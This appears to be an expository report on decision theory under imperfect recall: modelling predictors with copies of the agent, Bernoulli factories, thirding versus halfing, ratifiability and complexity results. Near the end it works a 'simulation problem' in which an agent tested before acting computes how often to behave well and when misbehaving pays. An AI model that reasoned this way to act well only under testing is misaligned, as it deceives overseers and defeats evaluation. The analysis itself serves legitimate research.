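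The original problem does not determine which of these numbers is right, because many recastings are equally faithful to it. Cooper and colleagues note that a dependant who can be modelled with N copies can also be modelled with N + 1, since g may ignore one of them. With one idle copy in each of Theodora's awakenings, every history has nine decision points, and Dorothea's credence in being herself falls to 1/9. The recasting can vary even with three copies. When exactly two copies cooperate, Theodora could cooperate with certainty for two of the three possible orders and with probability 1/2 for the third. The average is still 5/6, so F is the same, but the order of the copies now matters.

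Cooper and colleagues show that every valid set of copies leads to the same ratifiable policies, even though the agent's beliefs about where it is depend on the arbitrary choice of set. This is easy to see for the idle copies, because their choices affect nothing and adding them does not change the relative odds of the other seven decision points.

### Checking a finished recasting

The proof relies on assumptions that a modeller can easily violate. Step 2 multiplies the copies' probabilities, which is correct only if the copies randomise independently. If all three copies in one of Theodora's awakenings decided by the same coin toss, they would always agree, and Theodora would cooperate with probability 1/6 + (2/3)p, which is linear in p, unlike the original curve.

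The agent must also randomise independently of its copies. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an agent may buy one of two boxes for $1 or decline. A predictor runs one copy of the agent and puts $3 in the box that the copy does not take, or in a random box if the copy declines. With independent randomisation, the best policy is to take each box half the time, which is worth $0.50 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. If the agent and the copy always make the same choice, the agent loses $1 whenever it buys a box, so the best policy is to decline. But declining is not ratifiable, because a causal reasoner who expects the copy to decline will believe that each box has an even chance of holding $3, and will want to buy one.

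If the modeller follows the procedure, each visit to a tree takes exactly N decisions, so the rewritten problem is certain to end if the original is. If the number of copies is left open, the rewritten problem may never end. For example, the rule "run copies until one of them cooperates" never finishes for an agent who always defects.

The copies must also be unable to tell their situations apart, so a copy must not see the record, even though the record is part of the state it acts in. A copy that saw the record CC would know that its choice could not matter, and might choose differently from a copy that saw CD. The agent's policy would then need a separate probability for each record, and step 2 would no longer hold.

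If the original problem involves observations, the copies need to receive the relevant ones. In the earlier example with two transparent boxes, the predictor can run one copy and show it a full box.

Finally, the modeller should check that the copies reproduce F. Comparing the two at p = 0, 1/2 and 1 is quick but can fail to detect a wrong rule. For Theodora, the majority rule correctly gives 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 at these points, but so does a simpler rule under which Theodora runs a single copy and follows it with probability 5/6. The two rules differ at p = 1/4, where the majority rule gives 13/48, or about 0.27, and the single-copy rule gives 1/3.

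With a single copy per awakening, Dorothea's expected utility would be 25/12 − (4/3)p(1 − p), so she would do best to always cooperate or always defect. Her actual best policy, cooperating with probability 0.88, would have an expected utility of about 1.94 instead of 2.19. When there are two actions and F is a polynomial of degree at most N, N copies reproduce F exactly if they match it at any N + 1 different values of p. Theodora's three copies therefore need four test values. With more than two actions, comparing the coefficients directly is safer.

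### The cost in states

If the agent has |A| actions, each state of a dependant who runs N copies becomes

1 + |A| + |A|² + … + |A|^(N−1) = (|A|^N − 1) / (|A| − 1)

states. For Theodora this is seven. With two actions and 20 copies, it is 1,048,575.

If g depends only on how many copies chose each action, the modeller can reduce the number of states by keeping a running count instead of a full record, which merges states such as CD and DC. With two actions, this leaves N(N + 1)/2 states, or 210 for 20 copies, and each history still contains the same number of decisions. Cooper and colleagues prove when a suitable g exists, and their proof shows that the modeller can then always choose one that ignores the order of the actions.

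A more drastic simplification would be to let the dependant read the agent's policy directly. A predictor with access to an agent's source code might run it once, work out the probability of each action, and apply F to the result, without needing several samples. Cooper and colleagues consider this but find it unpromising, and illustrate the difficulty with another version of the two boxes, in which the predictor runs four copies. If all four buy the same box, it puts $3 in the other one; if all four decline, it puts $3 in a random box; and if they disagree, it leaves both boxes empty. The ex ante optimal policy is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time, choosing one box over the other by roughly 79 to 21.

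Suppose the favoured box is box 1, and the agent thinks it might be a single simulation whose whole policy the predictor will read. If it is the simulation, it should commit to box 2, so that the predictor fills box 1, which the real agent is more likely to take. If it is the real agent, it should also take box 2, because the predictor is more likely to have filled box 2. Either way, the agent wants to abandon the best policy. With four separate copies, the best policy is ratifiable, because a copy that takes box 2 while the other three decline, as they usually will, only breaks their unanimity and leaves both boxes empty.

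## Which responses copies can reproduce exactly

The tree construction starts from a number N and a rule g that together reproduce the dependant's behaviour. For Theodora's first dependence function, both followed from a little algebra, but her second, √(0.1 + 0.8p), does not look like the result of counting votes. Cooper and colleagues give an exact test for which functions have such an N and g.

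### The test

A dependant could be acting on N copies if and only if its dependence function F can be written as a polynomial of degree at most N in the probabilities of all the agent's actions, with no negative coefficients. With two actions, these probabilities are p and q = 1 − p. Because they add up to 1, the same function can be written in many ways. Theodora's first function has a negative coefficient when written in p alone but none in its Bernstein form, so it meets the condition.

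The test applies to the probability of each action the dependant might take, so with two actions, both F and 1 − F have to pass. For example, 4pq has no negative coefficients, but 1 − 4pq fails the test.

One half of the proof is short. If a dependant applies g to N copies, its probability of taking action a is

F(a | π₀) = Σ g(a | a₁…a_N) × π₀(a₁) × … × π₀(a_N)

where the sum runs over all possible lists. Every term has degree N, and its coefficient is a probability, so it cannot be negative.

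For the other half, suppose F is a polynomial of degree at most N with no negative coefficients. The method that gave Theodora's majority rule then produces a g with no negative values. These values must also add up to 1 across the dependant's actions, which means that the coefficients for each tally of the copies' actions must add up to the number of orders that produce it. With two actions, they do, because the dependant's probabilities always add up to 1, and so does (p + q)^N, whose coefficients count the orders. Two polynomials with all terms of degree N that agree whenever p + q = 1 must have the same coefficients, because multiplying p and q by any number t multiplies both polynomials by t^N. For Theodora and the tally of two C's and one D, the coefficients are 5/2 for cooperating and 1/2 for defecting, which add up to 3, the number of possible orders.

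No fixed number of copies can exactly reproduce the square root in the second version, because it is not a polynomial in p. If √(0.1 + 0.8p) were a polynomial of degree d, its square would have degree 2d, which is even. But its square is 0.1 + 0.8p, which has degree 1.

### How many copies a response needs

The degree of F sets a minimum for N, but the number of copies required can be much larger. The following example is original to this report but relies only on Cooper and colleagues' test.

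Suppose a predictor rewards decisiveness, and fills the opaque box with probability

F(p) = 1 − c × p(1 − p)

for some c between 0 and 4. It always fills the box for an agent who is certain to one-box or certain to two-box. For an agent who tosses a fair coin, the probability falls to 1 − c/4.

When c = 3, F = p² − pq + q². To reproduce this with two copies, the predictor would have to fill the box with probability 1 if the copies agreed and −1/2 if they disagreed, which is impossible. Multiplying F by p + q, which equals 1, gives p³ + q³, so the predictor can reproduce F by running three copies and filling the box exactly when all three agree. This response therefore needs three copies, even though it has degree 2.

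For general N, the coefficient of the term for k one-boxing copies is C(N, k) − c × C(N − 2, k − 1), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. Dividing by C(N, k) gives the predictor's rule:

g(k) = 1 − c × k(N − k) / (N(N − 1))

This is lowest when the copies split as evenly as possible. It stays at or above zero there if

- c ≤ 4N/(N + 1), when N is odd
- c ≤ 4 − 4/N, when N is even.

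| c | F at p = 1/2 | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 0.125 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 0.025 | 39 |
| 3.99 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 4 | 0 | No number is enough |

Two copies disagree with probability 2pq, which is at most 1/2. The predictor estimates this probability from the share of pairs in its sample that disagree, and in a small sample that share can be well above 1/2. Two copies form only one pair, so the share is 1 whenever they disagree, and a predictor with c above 2 would then have to lower its probability below zero. In larger samples the share can exceed 1/2 by less, but the closer F comes to zero, the smaller the excess that would require a negative probability.

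At c = 3.9, a modeller needs about 550 billion states for each of the predictor's decisions to keep a full record of the copies' choices, and still needs 780 to keep only a running count.

### When adding copies is enough

A modeller can look for a suitable N by adding one copy at a time. Let b(N, k) be the dependant's probability of cooperating when k of N copies cooperate. The values for N + 1 copies are averages of the values for N:

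b(N + 1, k) = k/(N + 1) × b(N, k − 1) + (1 − k/(N + 1)) × b(N, k)

This amounts to ignoring one of the N + 1 copies at random. Averaging a negative value with its neighbours can remove it. At c = 3, for example, the values went from 1, −1/2, 1 to 1, 0, 0, 1.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this search succeeds whenever F is a polynomial that gives each of the dependant's actions a positive probability under every policy, including the deterministic ones. As N grows, b(N, k) approaches F(k/N). Since F never reaches zero, its smallest value is positive, so with enough copies b is close enough to F to be positive too.

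The result is closely related to a theorem of George Pólya, which Nacu and Peres state for two variables in *Fast simulation of new coins from old* (2005). If all the terms of a polynomial in x and y have the same degree, and the polynomial is positive whenever x and y are, then multiplying it by x + y enough times removes every negative coefficient. In the search for N, the factor x + y is p + q, and each multiplication corresponds to one more copy.

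Cooper and colleagues' proof covers any number of actions. When every action has an appreciable share of the tally, the coefficient is close to a positive multiple of F evaluated at those shares. If an action is rare, the terms involving it contribute little, and the proof uses the case with one fewer action.

With two actions, they also give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Some fixed number of copies reproduces a polynomial F exactly when

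- F(p) is strictly between 0 and 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, or
- F is constant, equal to 0 or 1 everywhere.

F may therefore reach 0 or 1 when the agent's policy is deterministic. For example, p² is zero at p = 0, and a dependant produces it by running two copies and cooperating only if both cooperate. In general, we can factor out the powers of p and q that cause zeros at the endpoints, then apply the earlier result to what remains.

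Copies cannot exactly reproduce a response that reaches certainty anywhere in between. Cooper and colleagues' example is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 but rises to 1 at p = 1/2. If N copies could reproduce it, the dependant would have to defect whenever all N copies defect, because that is what happens at p = 0. But at p = 1/2 all N copies still defect with probability 1/2^N, and the dependant then defects when it should be certain to cooperate. With 20 copies this happens less than once in a million runs, but adding copies never reduces the probability to zero. The predictor with c = 4 has the same problem in reverse, because 1 − 4p(1 − p) is zero at p = 1/2.

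Certainty is possible at an interior policy only if every list leads to the same action, and then F is constant.

### Three or more actions

The two-action condition extends directly to a requirement that is necessary for copies to reproduce a response exactly, but Cooper and colleagues show that it is not sufficient. The requirement is that if a dependant never takes some action when the agent's policy is π, it also never takes that action under any policy that uses only actions that π uses. Copies always satisfy this, since any list that such a policy could produce is also possible under π.

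In their counterexample, the agent has three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The dependant takes action 1 with probability

f = ((p₁ − 1/2)² + p₃²/4) × p₃

and divides the remaining probability evenly between actions 2 and 3. Since f is zero only when p₃ is zero, it meets the extended condition.

To show that f is still impossible, they use a stronger requirement. Suppose policy π gives every action at least t times the probability that policy σ gives it, for some positive t. Then for N copies,

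F(a | π) ≥ t^N × F(a | σ)

for each action a of the dependant. One can think of an agent with policy π as following σ with probability t and some other policy the rest of the time. All N copies follow σ with probability t^N, and in that event the dependant behaves just as it would under σ.

Comparing π = (1/2, 1/2 − ε, ε) with σ = (0, 1 − ε, ε), where 0 < ε ≤ 1/4, shows that no number of copies can reproduce f exactly. Each probability in π is at least a third of the corresponding one in σ, so if N copies could reproduce f, f(π) would be at least (1/3)^N times f(σ). But f(π) is ε³/4 and f(σ) is ε(1 + ε²)/4, so their ratio is ε²/(1 + ε²). At ε = 0.01 this is about 1 in 10,000, so eight copies are too few, because the ratio would have to be at least 1 in 6,561. As ε shrinks, the ratio approaches 0, so for every N it eventually falls below (1/3)^N.

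Copies cannot reproduce f exactly. When p₃ is close to zero, p₁ + p₂ is close to 1, and f is close to p₃ × (1 − 4p₁p₂)/4. The terms containing a single factor of p₃ would therefore have to reproduce the predictor with c = 4, which no number of copies can do.

Cooper and colleagues show that the inequality is necessary but do not show that it is sufficient. With three or more actions, a modeller can reject a dependence function that violates the inequality and accept a polynomial that is positive everywhere. If a polynomial satisfies the inequality but is not positive everywhere, the modeller may have to look for a form of it without negative coefficients.

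### Letting the number of copies vary

A dependant need not decide in advance how many copies to run. Suppose Theodora runs copies of Dorothea in pairs until both members of a pair agree, and then does what they did. She cooperates with probability

F(p) = p² / (p² + q²)

which describes a twin who is more decisive than Dorothea. At p = 0.8 she cooperates with probability 0.94. This is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of copies would do, but she needs only 2/(p² + q²) copies on average, which is never more than four. Unlike the rule of running copies until one cooperates, this procedure also ends for deterministic policies, because the first pair always agrees.

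Probability theorists study the same question under the name of the *Bernoulli factory* problem. As Paes Leme and Schneider (2022), in *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories*, describe it, one has a coin with an unknown probability p of heads and may toss it as often as necessary. The aim is to produce a single result that is heads with probability f(p), for a given function f. John von Neumann solved an early case in 1951 by producing a fair coin from a biased one. One tosses the biased coin in pairs until the two tosses differ, and takes the first toss of that pair. In a recasting, each toss is the decision of a copy. (Paes Leme and Schneider allow several coins with different unknown biases, which corresponds to an agent whose policy has a separate probability for each observation.)

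In 1994, Michael Keane and George O'Brien determined which functions are possible. In Nacu and Peres's statement of their theorem, p ranges over values strictly between 0 and 1. A procedure that is certain to end exists exactly when f is constant, or when f is continuous and for some n

min(f(p), 1 − f(p)) ≥ min(p, 1 − p)^n

for all these values of p. The inequality is easy to motivate. If the procedure ever produces heads, it does so after some particular list of tosses. If that list has length n, its probability is at least min(p, 1 − p)^n whatever p is, so f(p) cannot be smaller. The same holds for tails. For example, e^(−1/p) is continuous and positive, but near p = 0 it falls below every power of p, so no procedure can produce it.

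The inequality also rules out 4p(1 − p), because 1 − f is zero at p = 1/2 while (1/2)^n is not. Even unlimited copies therefore cannot exactly reproduce a response that reaches certainty at an interior policy. *Simulating Events of Unknown Probabilities via Reverse Time Martingales* (2009) gives the similar example of min(2p, 1), a dependant twice as likely to cooperate as the agent until it reaches certainty. If the dependant's probability levels off at 0.98 instead, a procedure exists, even though the function has a kink and so is not a polynomial.

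When p = 0 or p = 1, the policy is deterministic and the copies supply no randomness. The rule g already lets a dependant toss coins of its own, and *Nearly optimal Bernoulli factories for linear functions* (2013) also includes outside randomness in its definition of a Bernoulli factory. With that randomness, Keane and O'Brien's method works for deterministic policies too. According to *Bernoulli factories and duality in Wright-Fisher and Allen-Cahn models of population genetics* (2023), the method first picks stage k with probability (1/4) × (3/4)^(k−1). Each stage has its own fixed number of tosses and its own rule for turning the share of heads into a result. In the recast problem, chance would first select one of infinitely many finite trees, and the copies would then act in that tree.

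### How quickly the procedure ends

Keane and O'Brien's theorem guarantees that the procedure ends but gives no estimate of how long it takes. Nacu and Peres connect the speed to the smoothness of f. After n tosses, the probability that the procedure has produced heads is a polynomial at or below f, and the probability that it has not produced tails is a polynomial at or above f. These polynomials differ by the probability that the procedure needs more than n tosses, so a fast procedure requires polynomials that converge to f quickly.

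The table gives their results for policies in a closed interval strictly between 0 and 1, where f also stays strictly between 0 and 1.

| Requirement on the number of copies | Condition on f | Is the condition sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to be finite | f is continuous | Yes |
| Its average stays below some fixed limit | f changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in p | Nacu and Peres leave this open |
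| The chance of needing more than n falls exponentially with n | f is real analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point | Yes |

To prove the last result, Nacu and Peres construct a fast procedure for 2p on a range of p that stops short of 1/2. From this they build procedures for sums, differences and products, then for power series. Their general algorithm is hard to run because it has to handle sets of exponential size, and *Exact sampling for intractable probability distributions via a Bernoulli factory* (2010) reports finding no practical implementation. The 2009 paper on reverse time martingales gives a more practical version for the doubling function.

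### Theodora's square root

Theodora's second dependence function passes these tests. A copy of Dorothea who takes the same drug cooperates with probability r = 0.1 + 0.8p, which is between 0.1 and 0.9 for every policy. The square root of r is real analytic on that range and stays strictly between 0 and 1, so a fast procedure exists by Nacu and Peres's theorem. The procedure works even for deterministic policies because the drug makes a copy's choices random.

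One can write an explicit procedure using the power series of the square root:

1. Run a copy of Dorothea, replacing its action with a random one with probability 0.2.
2. If the resulting action is C, Theodora cooperates.
3. If it is D, and this was the kth copy, Theodora defects with probability 1/(2k). Otherwise, return to step 1.

At p = 1/2, where r is also 1/2, the first copy leads Theodora to cooperate with probability 0.5. The second adds 0.125 and the third about 0.047. In general, the contributions add up to

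r × (1 + (1/2)(1 − r) + (3/8)(1 − r)² + …) = r/√r = √r

which is exactly √(0.1 + 0.8p). The average number of copies is 1/√r, or about 1.05 if Dorothea always cooperates and 3.16 if she always defects. The probability of needing more than k copies is at most 0.9^k.

Theodora needs an unlimited record to keep count of the copies, because the probability in step 3 depends on k. No procedure with finitely many states could replace this one, since such a procedure always produces a ratio of two polynomials. *New coins from old*, a 2002 preprint by Elchanan Mossel and Yuval Peres, proves a precise version of this result and shows how to produce √p with a machine that has an unlimited stack of memory. The pairs procedure needs only three states for each of Theodora's decisions, one for the first copy in a pair and two for the second, depending on what the first one did.

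Cooper and colleagues proved that the recasting preserves dynamics and expected utility, and that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, but only for trees in which each dependant runs a fixed, finite number of copies. The first result extends easily to Theodora's procedure, because each of her decisions still ends with probability 1 and still produces C with probability F(p). The second seems likely to extend too, given how quickly the procedure ends, but that would need a separate proof.

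Such a proof needs more than a procedure that ends with probability 1. Suppose Dorothea takes no drug and Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability √p. The same procedure then works without the random replacement in step 1, and takes 1/√p copies on average. *An asymptotically optimal Bernoulli factory for certain functions* (2016) shows that a finite average is possible for √p, and that for any fast algorithm the average grows without limit as p approaches 0.

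At p = 0, the procedure is still certain to end, but its expected number of copies is infinite. Generalised thirding then gives Dorothea no usable credences, because it divides the expected number of times each decision point occurs by an infinite total. No other procedure avoids this. At p = 0 every copy defects and Theodora must defect too, so she can cooperate only if at least one copy does. If the expected number of copies at p = 0 were a finite number m, her probability of cooperating would be at most m × p, which is less than the required √p when p is small enough.

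## Choosing well in the rewritten problem

Once copies of the agent have replaced everything else that depends on its policy, the agent faces a problem of imperfect recall. A causal reasoner needs a rule for self-locating beliefs to choose in this problem, and some rules lead it to deviate from the ex ante optimal policy.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver is going home on a motorway with two exits that look the same. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

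Let p be the probability that he continues at an exit. His ex ante expected utility is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. The driver gains from randomising because he cannot deliberately treat the two exits differently.

Suppose the driver has no way to randomise, and so plans to continue. When he comes to an exit, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from continuing. His plan was the best one available when he made it, and he has learned nothing since that he did not expect to learn, yet he now wants to abandon it. If he acts on this argument whenever it occurs to him, he will leave at the first exit and get 0.

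Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He should take it as given that he will follow his plan at the other exit, and ask whether the plan still makes sense at this one. This is the test of ratifiability. Always continuing fails it, as the calculation above shows. Whether continuing with probability 2/3 passes depends on how likely he thinks he is to be at each exit.

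### Thirding and halfing

Generalised thirding (GT) weights each decision point by the expected number of times it occurs. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so his credences are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), or 3/5 and 2/5 when p = 2/3. If he is at the first exit and continues, he can expect (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 from following his policy at the second. The two actions are then worth

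- continuing: (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6
- exiting: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6

He has no reason to deviate, so the best policy is ratifiable.

The name "thirding" comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought to philosophers' attention in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory in between. Thirders think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. Halfers think she should stay at 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake at least once.

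Halfing also extends to other problems. The agent keeps the ordinary probability of each history, given that it contains at least one decision point, and divides that probability equally among the decision points in the history. (Halfers disagree about what Beauty should believe if she then learns that it is Monday. "Double halfers" still give heads 1/2, while others condition on the news in the usual way and move to 2/3. The difference does not arise when all decision points look alike.)

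A halfing driver with p = 2/3 gives probability 1/3 to the history in which he leaves at the first exit, and divides the other 2/3 equally between the two exits. His credence in being at the first exit is therefore 2/3. Continuing is worth about 1.67 and exiting about 1.33, so he wants to continue for certain. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable. The only policy that a causal reasoner with halfing beliefs can ratify is to continue with probability about 0.74, which has an ex ante utility of 1.32.

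### Why every optimal policy is ratifiable under GT

The driver's indifference at p = 2/3 is an instance of Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem about problems in which every dependant is an exact copy of the agent. For a policy π, let n(s) be the expected number of times that decision point s occurs, and let N be the sum of these numbers. Let V(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a once at s and following π everywhere else, and V(s, π) the expected utility of following π at s too. Under GT, the causal expected utility of action a is

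C(a) = Σ (n(s)/N) × V(s, a)

and C(π) is the same sum with V(s, π) in place of V(s, a). The proof considers a small change in the policy.

1. At every decision point, the agent now takes action a with a small probability ε, and otherwise follows π.
2. The chance that this replaces two or more actions in the same history is of order ε². For small ε, almost all of the change in expected utility comes from single replacements.
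3. The expected number of replacements at s is ε × n(s), and each one changes expected utility by V(s, a) − V(s, π).
4. Adding these up, ex ante expected utility changes by approximately ε × Σ n(s) × (V(s, a) − V(s, π)), which equals ε × N × (C(a) − C(π)).
5. If π is ex ante optimal, no small change can improve it. Since N is positive, C(a) cannot be greater than C(π) for any action a, so π is ratifiable.

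With two actions, step 4 implies that the slope of ex ante utility in p is N times the causal advantage of the action taken with probability p. For the driver, the slope is 4 − 6p and N is 1 + p, so continuing has a causal advantage of (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

This also explains why all valid sets of copies lead to the same ratifiable policies. Adding idle copies to Dorothea's problem raises N from 7 to 9, which multiplies all her causal advantages by 7/9. The ex ante utility function stays the same, so no advantage changes sign.

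Piccione and Rubinstein called GT "consistency". Rachael Briggs reached related conclusions about Sleeping Beauty in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), and Jessica Taylor gave a version in 2016 for agents that make different observations but remember none of them.

### When the belief rule changes the choice

In the original version of the 75% predictor, with a million dollars at stake, thirders and halfers both take one box. They can disagree if the prize is smaller, for example if the opaque box holds $2,500 or nothing and the transparent one still holds $1,000. This variation is not in Cooper and colleagues' paper, but it uses their model.

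Always one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, and always two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so one-boxing is better by $250 ex ante.

In the model where the predictor first tosses a coin to decide whether to run a copy, the credence in being the copy is 1/3 under GT and 1/4 under halfing. The copy's choice is worth $2,500 and the real agent's is worth $1,000, so the causal advantage of one-boxing is

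- under GT: (1/3) × $2,500 − (2/3) × $1,000 ≈ $167
- under halfing: (1/4) × $2,500 − (3/4) × $1,000 = −$125

The thirder takes one box and the halfer takes both. The expected number of decision points is 1.5, and multiplying the advantage the thirder calculates for one-boxing by 1.5 gives the ex ante difference of $250. The same disagreement arises for any prize between $2,000 and $3,000.

The halfer's choice also depends on which of two equivalent models they use. If the predictor always runs the copy and tosses the coin afterwards, every history contains two decision points, and both rules give a credence of 1/2 in being the copy. The copy's choice now changes the chance of a full box by only 1/2, so it is worth $1,250. One-boxing has an advantage of 0.5 × $1,250 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $125, so the halfer takes one box. A causal halfer therefore needs to know which procedure the predictor uses,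 even though each policy has the same expected utility under both.

### Halfing with evidential reasoning

Halfing works better with EDT. An evidential driver who considers a new probability of continuing takes it as evidence that he uses the same probability at the other exit, so he compares whole policies. Because halfing gives each history its ordinary probability, his expected utility for a policy is the ex ante one, 4p − 3p². He maximizes it by choosing p = 2/3.

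Combining EDT with GT double-counts, because GT gives extra weight to histories with two decision points and EDT then changes the action at both points. The driver would therefore maximise (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and continue too rarely.

| | Probability of continuing | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with GT | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT with halfing | 0.67 | 1.33 |

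Piccione and Rubinstein also showed that EDT with halfing succeeds, as did Briggs, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) treat both successful combinations in general. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) reprove that every ex ante optimal policy passes the test for EDT with halfing, and that every policy that passes that test also passes the one for CDT with GT. The converse of each claim is false.

If all decision points look alike, EDT with halfing accepts only ex ante optimal policies. CDT with GT still has a use, because EDT with halfing does not supply the causal justification that recasting is meant to give. Vincent Conitzer showed in 2015 that the optimality guarantee of EDT with halfing can fail if the agent treats its choice after one observation as evidence about its choice after a different but symmetrical one.

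### Ratifiable policies that are not optimal

A causal reasoner with GT beliefs can always endorse the best policy, but may be able to endorse worse ones as well. In the first version of Dorothea's problem, Cooper and colleagues calculate the causal advantage of cooperating as

(6/7) × 4F(p) × p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2

The first term is the chance of being one of the copies multiplied by the benefit of that copy's vote. The second is the chance of being Dorothea herself multiplied by the 2 she gives up by cooperating. A randomising policy is ratifiable only if the terms balance, which happens at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88.

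| p | Causal advantage of cooperating | Ratifiable? | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2/7 | Yes | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0 | Yes | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 0 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | −2/7 | No | 2.08 |

At p = 0, Dorothea expects the other two copies in any awakening to defect. Her vote alone would not change the majority, so she has nothing to gain by cooperating. At p = 1, her vote alone would not change the majority either, but she would rather defect even though the policy is to cooperate. The two policies have the same ex ante utility, but only p = 0 is ratifiable.

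The policy at p ≈ 0.36 is the worst of all, but Dorothea can still ratify it because her two actions are equally good at that point. The policy is also unstable. If she expects to cooperate slightly more often, cooperating becomes the better action, and if she expects to cooperate slightly less often, defecting does. Repeatedly adjusting her policy toward the better action would take her to 0.88 if she started above 0.36 and to 0 if she started below it.

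A change to the driver's payoffs makes the gap larger. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2. Always continuing is the best policy. But a driver who expects always to exit is certain that he is at the first exit. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the second and get 0, so he prefers to exit. Always exiting is therefore ratifiable, even though it is worth half as much as the best policy.

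Some critics find it absurd that a theory of rational choice could permit this. The driver knows that he will reason the same way at both exits, so it seems strange for him to decide against continuing because he expects to exit later. A causal theorist can answer that his present choice still has no effect on the later one. On this view, he is like someone on a team whose members want the same outcome but cannot talk to each other. Each does the best they can given what the others will do, and the team may still be stuck with a bad arrangement. This answer is consistent, but it means the theorem shows only that the best policy is *permissible*. To reach that policy, the agent needs another way to choose among ratifiable policies. It could choose the one with the highest ex ante utility, but it would then be relying on the standard that causal reasoning was supposed to justify.

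EDT with halfing excludes the bad policy here because the driver has only one kind of decision to make. With several observations, it can fail to exclude a bad policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent who chooses left or right at two points that it can tell apart, but who has forgotten the first choice when it makes the second. Two rights are worth 2, two lefts are worth 1, and a mismatch is worth less than either. If the agent expects to go left at one point, it should go left at the other, whichever theory it uses. The payoff for two rights could be any larger number, so there is no limit to how much worse a stable policy can be than the best one.

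### How hard the best policy is to find

Dorothea's best policy is at the highest point of a curve, which is easy to find because she has only two actions and no observations. Problems with many actions or many observations can be much harder. The size of a problem here is the size of its decision tree. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart.

Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. A fast general method for deciding this would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found any, including many scheduling and routing problems. The result holds even for trees three moves deep with a single information set, so it covers the basic form of the rewritten problem. Finding the best ratifiable policy is also NP-hard, because every optimal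 policy is ratifiable.

Finding *some* ratifiable policy is easier. By the result about slopes, the ratifiable policies are the points that mathematicians call Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points, where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order. An algorithm can look for one by repeatedly moving uphill. The 2024 paper compares the difficulty of the three tasks:

| Precision required | Decide whether a target utility is reachable | Find a policy stable under EDT with halfing | Find a ratifiable policy under CDT with GT |
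|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | No result known | No result known |
| Error may be exponentially small | NP-complete | PLS-complete, for a fixed number of actions | CLS-complete |
| Error shrinks only polynomially | NP-complete | Polynomial time, for a fixed number of actions | Polynomial time |

The existential theory of the reals covers questions about whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution, and is at least as hard as NP. PLS and CLS are classes of problems in which some method of local improvement always reaches a solution but may take very long. Researchers believe that neither class has fast general algorithms. The fixed number of actions in the middle column is the number available at each information set.

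Exact answers are difficult partly because the probabilities may be irrational. For example, Dorothea's 0.88 is a rounded root of a degree-five polynomial.

Checking a policy is also easier under CDT with GT. One only has to compare the causal expected utility of each action, because a mixture of actions can never beat the best of them, as it sometimes can under EDT. In the 2024 paper's version of the driver, there are three exits and only the third is worth anything. A driver who always exits gets nothing, and neither continuing once nor always continuing would help him, so CDT with GT ratifies the policy. An evidential driver would reject it, because continuing with some probability between 0 and 1 gives him a chance of leaving at the third exit.

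### Algorithms and how well they do

Until recently, researchers mostly worked through such problems by hand. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, provide the first set of benchmarks for them and compare eight algorithms on 61 problems. The problems come from three families:

- *Simulation problems.* A tester may run the agent several times before letting it act for real. If it misbehaves in a test, the process ends.
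- *Detection problems.* The agent searches a network for members of hidden groups, but for reasons of privacy has to forget every candidate who turns out not to belong. On a grid this resembles the game Battleship, played by someone who remembers only the hits.
- *Random problems.* The researchers generate the tree, the information sets and the payoffs at random.

Simulation problems are the closest to a recast Newcomb's problem. In one small example, the agent gets 10 for the act that the tester wants to prevent and 1 for the act that the tester wants. The tester runs up to two tests. If it decides on each one separately, with probability 4/5, and the agent behaves well with probability g, the agent's expected utility is

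(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

The first factor is the probability that the agent gets to act for real. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives an expected utility of 2.43. Always misbehaving gives only 2, but it is also ratifiable. An agent that expects to misbehave everywhere gains little from passing one test, because it would probably face another and fail.

One of the eight algorithms, the commercial solver Gurobi, searches for the global optimum and can prove that it has found it. The other seven look for ratifiable policies. Three of these are forms of gradient descent, which here means moving the policy a small step in the direction that raises expected utility fastest, then adjusting it so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the basic version, the user has to choose the step size.

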